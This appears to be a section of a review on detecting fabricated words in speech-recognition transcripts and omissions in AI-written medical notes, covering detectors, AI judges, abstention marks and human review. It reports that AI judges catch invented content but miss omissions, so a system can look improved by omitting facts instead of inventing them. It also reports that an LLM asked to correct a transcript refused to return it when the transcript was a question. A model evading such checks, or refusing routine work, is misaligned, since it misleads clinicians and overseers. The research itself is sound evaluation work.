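Barański and colleagues used their annotated earnings-call clips to test seven text measures, including WER and BERTScore. They report each measure's ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen transcript with a fabrication scores worse on it than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect measure gives 100%. No measure exceeded 81% across the seven recognisers. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is according to a language model, was one of the two weakest, at 62% or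 less.

A working detector also needs a threshold for raising a warning. Precision is the share of its warnings that are correct, recall is the share of fabrications it finds, and F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives F1 scores for detectors tested on Whisper large-v3. It combines results from Barański and colleagues with those of Jasiński and colleagues, who studied the same clips in more depth.

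| Detector | Needs a correct transcript | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper's own three confidence checks | No | 23.6% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, without a correct transcript | No | 32.8% |
| Combined text measures, without a correct transcript | No | 37.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | Yes | 40.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Yes | 41.6% |
| Internal states from three decoder layers, after the last token | No | 56.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, with Whisper's stock phrases and ten examples | Yes | 58.7% |
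| Internal states at every token | No | 62.1% |
| Combined text measures | Yes | 62.8% |
| Text measures plus internal states | Yes | 68.3% |

Without a correct transcript, the best evidence of fabrication came from Whisper's internal states, which, unlike the finished text, still carry information about the audio. The three-layer detector passes these states to a simple classifier, which had a precision of 53.9% and a recall of 58.5%. Reading the states at every token raised F1 to 62.1%, almost the same as for text measures that used the correct transcript. Combining the two gave the best result, 68.3%, but this also requires a correct transcript, which isn't available in everyday use.

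GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than the internal-state detectors, even though they had the correct text. About 70% of GPT-4o mini's warnings were false, and Gemini 2.0 Flash found only 35.7% of the fabrications. A language model can identify a wrong word by comparing two texts, but it cannot determine from text alone whether the word resembles the sound, which is what the annotators were judging. Gains from Gemini 3.0 Flash and a better prompt suggest that current models could do better than these older ones.

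The published rates imply that about 15% of the 745 test clips, or some 110, contained a fabrication. The three-layer detector would find about 65 of these and raise about 55 false alarms. Its warnings would be much less reliable where fabrication is rare. If only 15 of 1,000 clips contained one, the detector would, at the same rates, find nine and raise about 86 false alarms. Clearer recordings might cause fewer false alarms, but Barański and colleagues did not test this.

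### Moving a detector to new data

Text measures transfer well between recognisers. Barański and colleagues trained a classifier on the outputs of six recognisers and tested it on the seventh. Its average ROC-AUC was 82.8%, compared with 82.9% when it was trained and tested on the same recogniser.

The three-layer detector also worked on speech to which researchers had added other sounds, with an F1 of 77.3%, compared with 56.1% on earnings calls. The two scores are hard to compare because F1 tends to rise when fabrications are more common, and the published rates imply that nearly half of the transcripts with added sounds contained one. The detector found a larger share of the fabrications in this test (73.3% against 58.5%), but it also flagged about 14% of the clean transcripts, compared with about 9% on the earnings calls. The tests also used different definitions, since any added word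 counted as a fabrication in the new data.

Waldendorf and colleagues looked for signs of fabrication in the decoder's attention weights. During a correct transcription, some attention heads move steadily forward through the recording. In one of Voxtral's fabrications, such a head settled on the beginning of the recording instead. The researchers measured how much attention went to the audio rather than the text already written, how much it changed from token to token, and how widely it was spread. They then trained simple classifiers on transcripts of parliamentary speech in four languages.

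On other parliamentary recordings, the best attention-based classifier for Voxtral had an F1 of 64%, compared with 42% for the best measure of the model's uncertainty about its tokens. For Qwen2-Audio, the scores were 56% and 50%.

On noisy phone calls, the classifiers lost their advantage over simple uncertainty measures. The classifiers for Qwen2-Audio flagged 67–79% of the transcripts, although only about 21% were labelled as fabrications. Their best F1 was 45%, compared with 58% for the best uncertainty measure. For Voxtral, the best classifier and the best uncertainty measure both scored 55%. The Qwen2-Audio classifiers still ranked transcripts fairly well by how likely they were to be fabricated, so a new threshold might have removed many of the false alarms. Classifiers trained on transcription failed almost completely on speech translation, where they flagged 84–90% of the outputs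 although only 5% were labelled as fabrications.

The transcription labels came from the automatic rule that had found only 44% of the fabrications in a hand-checked sample. For translation, the researchers labelled as fabrications the 5% of outputs with the lowest scores on an automatic quality measure. Neither method is designed to pick out short, plausible inventions, so we can learn little from the results about whether attention reveals them.

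### Simple checks and their blind spots

Running a recogniser twice, as Koenecke and colleagues did, exposes only inventions that change between runs.

A second recogniser is more informative, but two recognisers can make the same error. In the earnings-call study, all seven recognisers invented the same 13 words and phrases, such as "thank you". The three OpenAI models invented especially similar phrases, while those invented by Parakeet, the transducer, differed most from the rest. A recogniser of a different design therefore seems a better check on Whisper than another version of Whisper. However, Barański and colleagues compared lists of phrases and did not calculate how often two recognisers invented the same phrase on the same clip.

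Models with different designs may also have been trained on the same faulty transcripts. Zolkepli points out that Distil-Whisper, NVIDIA's Canary-1B-v2 and a later version of Parakeet were all trained on Whisper's output.

Forced alignment uses a separate model to match each word in a finished transcript to the stretch of audio that fits it best. An invented word should fit poorly, but Jasiński and colleagues found that the fit score had a ROC-AUC of only 60.8%. The model has to place every word somewhere, so it may match an invented "okay" to a breath or a similar syllable. The number of characters per second did slightly better, at 68.2%. It can reveal an invented recipe sentence squeezed into two seconds, but one extra word barely changes it.

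Filtering out silence prevents some fabrications, but not those that replace or accompany speech. It can also remove quiet speech, as happened with the whispered recordings. *SURE-Voice* (2026) tested filters that decide whether a clip contains usable speech before it reaches an audio-language model. A rule based on loudness alone tended to keep clips, while one that also used the sound's frequencies rejected too much real speech. A filter with an additional confidence check raised the share of unusable clips that Qwen2-Audio handled correctly from 1.4% to 91.4%, with 83.3% accuracy on usable speech. Most remaining errors involved sounds such as crying, laughter, breathing and clapping.

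### AI judges and missing facts

Developers often use another language model to check AI-written medical notes against the transcript for errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models detect omissions as well as false content.

According to the researchers' AI-based audit, all 98 clinician-written notes they examined differed from the consultation in at least one important way, so they could not assume the notes were correct. They therefore listed the facts in each transcript, corrected the note to match the list, and made flawed copies, each with one fact removed, added or altered. The main test used 293 copies with an omission and 202 with added or altered content.

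Paired discrimination is the share of cases in which a judge rates a flawed copy of a note below the correct note, with ties counting as half. A judge that cannot tell them apart scores 0.50. Eight versions of a general-purpose judge scored 0.79–0.94 on added or altered content, but only 0.50–0.63 on omissions. The judge can compare a false sentence with the transcript, but an omission leaves nothing in the note to check.

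Listing the facts first turns the search for omissions into a series of specific questions, such as whether the note mentions a penicillin allergy. Fox and colleagues tried this in two ways. One used separate steps to extract the facts, grade their importance and check each against the note. The other used a single prompt that told the model to list and check the facts, and let it reason at greater length.

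| Judge | Paired score, added or altered content | Paired score, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Correct notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight general judges | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate fact checks | 0.66 | 0.80 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt that lists facts first | 0.98 | 0.67 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Both methods found more omissions but still missed most of them. The separate checks became much worse at detecting false content, because a list of facts from the transcript has no entry for something nobody said. Extra reasoning alone did not explain the improvement in detecting omissions. In a smaller test, extra reasoning raised an ordinary judge's omission score from 0.57 to 0.67, while separate fact checks without extra reasoning reached 0.79.

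Both methods usually failed to flag a fact missing from one section of the note when it appeared in another. The single prompt flagged 4 of 57 such omissions. A doctor who checks the allergies section may miss an allergy that the note mentions only under the treatment plan.

The thresholds also failed to transfer to notes from the three commercial scribes in Fox and colleagues' census. The single prompt flagged 85.1% of notes with a confirmed omission, but also 44.2% of those in which Fox and colleagues had found no error. Some of the apparent false alarms may be real omissions that they missed. With a threshold chosen for these notes, the prompt flagged 32.2% of the notes with confirmed omissions and 5.2% of the others.

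If a monitor mainly detects fabrication, a system can appear to improve when it starts omitting facts instead of inventing them. One of the general judges flagged 84.0% of notes with added or altered content but only 9.6% of those with omissions. Suppose a scribe invents a fact in each of 20 notes, and after an update it omits a real fact from each instead. The judge would flag about 17 notes before the update and about two after it, although all 20 would still be wrong.

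This failure to catch omissions can be deliberate. The judge in Composo's own evaluation product had instructions not to count omissions as errors. Deleting that instruction left its omission score almost unchanged, at 0.51 compared with 0.52 before. Telling it to look for important omissions raised the score only to 0.56.

### Training a recogniser to write less

Retrained models also need to be tested on recordings both with and without speech. In 31 of Zolkepli's 33 pairs of models, adding synthetic speech of Whisper's stock phrases to the training reduced the amount of invented text. The two exceptions show that a fabrication rate can mislead on its own. In the more extreme pair, the model trained without the spoken phrases wrote words for 7.1% of real recordings without a voice, compared with 24.1% for the model trained with them. But it recovered only 29.2% of the phrases when a synthetic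 voice spoke them, compared with 81.6%, and its WER on audiobooks was 11.3%, compared with 4.7%.

Filtering fabrications out of training transcripts may not stop a new model from fabricating either. Zolkepli argues that when developers train a recogniser on Whisper's output, the filter removes the clips on which Whisper failed. The new model then has almost no examples of music or noise paired with an empty transcript, so it cannot learn to leave such recordings blank. The argument is plausible, but he did not test it by training one model on filtered transcripts and another on corrected ones.

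Developers can also change how a trained model decodes. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala removed patterns of decoder activity associated with invented text, which made Whisper more likely to classify a clip as silent. When they applied this method only to doubtful clips, the share of non-speech clips for which Whisper produced text fell from 31.3% to 3.7%, averaged over their tests. But the three Whisper models also rejected between 0.4% and 10% of real speech clips, depending on the model and the recordings.

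Losing real speech is a bigger problem when most of the audio contains speech. On the recordings used to choose settings for large-v3, the change reduced the share of non-speech clips with invented text from 41.9% to 8.2%, but with the change, Whisper rejected 1.85% of speech clips. Out of 1,000 clips, 20 of them without speech, this would prevent invented text in about seven but leave out about 18 clips of real speech, a few of which Whisper might have rejected anyway. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala suggest flagging doubtful segments for review instead of discarding them.

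Whisper's settings for rejecting silent, repetitive or low-confidence segments are not always available. vLLM, a program used to run models in production, has none of them, according to Zolkepli.

Some developers use a language model to correct transcripts. Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification*, found that simply asking the model for corrections could introduce new errors. When one transcript was a question, the model replied that it could not answer instead of returning the transcript. It added a quotation to another and returned nothing for a third. The researchers then had GPT-4o decide whether a transcript needed correction, work through the doubtful words step by step, and verify the result.

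On one set of Chinese recordings, this lowered the character error rate from 5.06% to 4.32%. Substitutions fell from 4.65% to 3.67%, but deletions (missing characters) rose from 0.29% to 0.44% and insertions (added characters) rose from 0.12% to 0.21%.

### Marking gaps instead of guessing

An abstention mark shows the reader where something is missing. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *RAS*, trained Whisper-Tiny, the smallest Whisper model, to print a placeholder for words it could not recognise reliably. They also developed a score that, unlike WER, treats a mark differently from a wrong word:

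RAS = (correct words − error cost) / words in the reference

Each wrong, missing or extra word carries a one-point penalty. To set the penalty for placeholders, the researchers asked 42 people to choose the more reliable of two transcripts. One contained errors, and in the other, placeholders covered those errors and a few correct words. Their choices implied a penalty of about half a point for each word a placeholder covers.

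Even this score encourages a lot of guessing. When someone has definitely spoken, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p) on average, while a mark scores −0.5. Guessing therefore scores better on average whenever p is above 0.25, even if the guess would be wrong almost three times out of four.

The table shows the results on audiobooks and on speech that mixes English and Mandarin. All figures are percentages of the number of words in the reference.

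| Version of Whisper-Tiny | Correct words, audiobooks | Error cost, audiobooks | Correct words, mixed speech | Error cost, mixed speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.62 | 7.59 | 58.74 | 69.68 |
| Low-confidence words replaced by marks | 93.49 | 6.98 | 55.95 | 62.45 |
| Trained on transcripts with marks | 92.77 | 5.81 | 65.20 | 24.66 |
| Then trained to maximise RAS | 93.76 | 5.65 | 73.91 | 29.40 |

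A simple confidence threshold removed some errors but also hid correct words, nearly 3 per 100 in the mixed speech. Training reduced errors much more. On audiobooks, the fully trained model lost no correct words overall, so a system that abstains does not always record less. Part of the large gain on mixed speech came from better recognition, because the model had also trained on that kind of speech. The final training step raised the error score on mixed speech from 24.66 to 29.40. Huang and colleagues explain that the model gained more from additional correct words than it lost through wrong guesses, as the calculation above would predict.

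Instructions alone do not reliably get models to abstain at the right times. In *SURE-Voice*, researchers told three models to answer "ABSTAIN" when a clip had no clear speech or no single main speaker. Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni abstained too often on usable speech, while Qwen-Audio-Chat mostly ignored the instruction. *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026) describes a classifier that uses Qwen2-Audio's internal states, before the model answers a question, to predict how often its answers would be wrong. A high predicted error rate can then trigger abstention before the model writes anything.

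### What human reviewers notice

Most products leave the final check to a person. Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors do this in an experiment separate from their audit of AI scribes. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes how they gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-written replies, four of which contained errors. According to Epocrates, 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to correct the errors adequately. Fox and colleagues report that the doctors caught between a quarter and a third of both omissions and factual errors. Human reviewers may therefore miss many errors, but they may not be especially weak at catching omissions, as AI judges are. However, the doctors were checking replies to patients, not notes.

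Reviewers did better at catching one conspicuous fabrication. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI-written drafts that found six omissions and one fabrication, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who edited that draft removed the false procedures, and only the least experienced left them in. The doctors' own notes lacked the omitted items in 21 of 36 cases, which suggests that many of those items were not important enough to record. A single fabrication is too little evidence to estimate how often doctors catch fabrications in general.

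Careful editing can still remove many errors. *For the record*, a 2026 review of medical transcription, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also warns that omissions may be harder to find. In one simulation, doctors spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each AI-written note, which offsets some of the time an AI scribe saves.

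Doctors vary widely in how much they edit their notes. In *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, 41% of the British general practitioners who used scribes said they corrected nearly all their notes, while 16% said they corrected 10% or fewer. These figures are the doctors' own estimates and exclude errors the doctors never noticed.

None of these experiments compared fluent errors with garbled ones in the same documents. They show that reviewers miss plausible errors, but not how many more reviewers would catch if the errors were visibly broken. Researchers could test this by giving reviewers two versions of the same record, one with a false drug name and the other with a garbled name or a marked gap in its place.

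### Safeguards for people who keep records

Keeping the original recording is the best-supported safeguard against fabrication. Annotators who listened to the earnings calls agreed closely about which words were invented, while detectors that had none of the audio, the model's internal states or a correct transcript did poorly. If an organisation deletes its recordings, the reviewer has to rely on memory or on how plausible the text sounds. Recordings of medical consultations are sensitive, so they need secure storage and a limit on how long they are kept.

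Linking each passage to its timestamp or page region would make it quicker to compare with the source. However, a link only shows where to look, because alignment software assigns times to invented words too. Links can also help reveal omissions if the software highlights speech or parts of a page that have no corresponding text. This would work best for transcripts and copied documents. For consultation notes, most of the highlighted speech would be things the scribe was right to leave out, so a list of essential facts, such as allergies, medicines and follow-up instructions, is more useful.

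Systems should mark passages they cannot make out instead of guessing or deleting them, and editors should keep each mark unless they can work out the passage from the source. Huang and colleagues' results support this approach for speech, as long as developers also measure how many correct words the marks replace.

Routine checks should include randomly chosen records, not only those a detector has flagged. To find fabrications, the reviewer starts with the text and looks for support for each statement in the source. To find omissions, the reviewer starts with the source and checks whether each important fact reached the record. Small samples can easily miss rare errors. If 1.4% of segments contain a fabrication, a random sample of 100 has about a 24% chance of containing none, and a 95% chance of including at least one requires about 213 segments.
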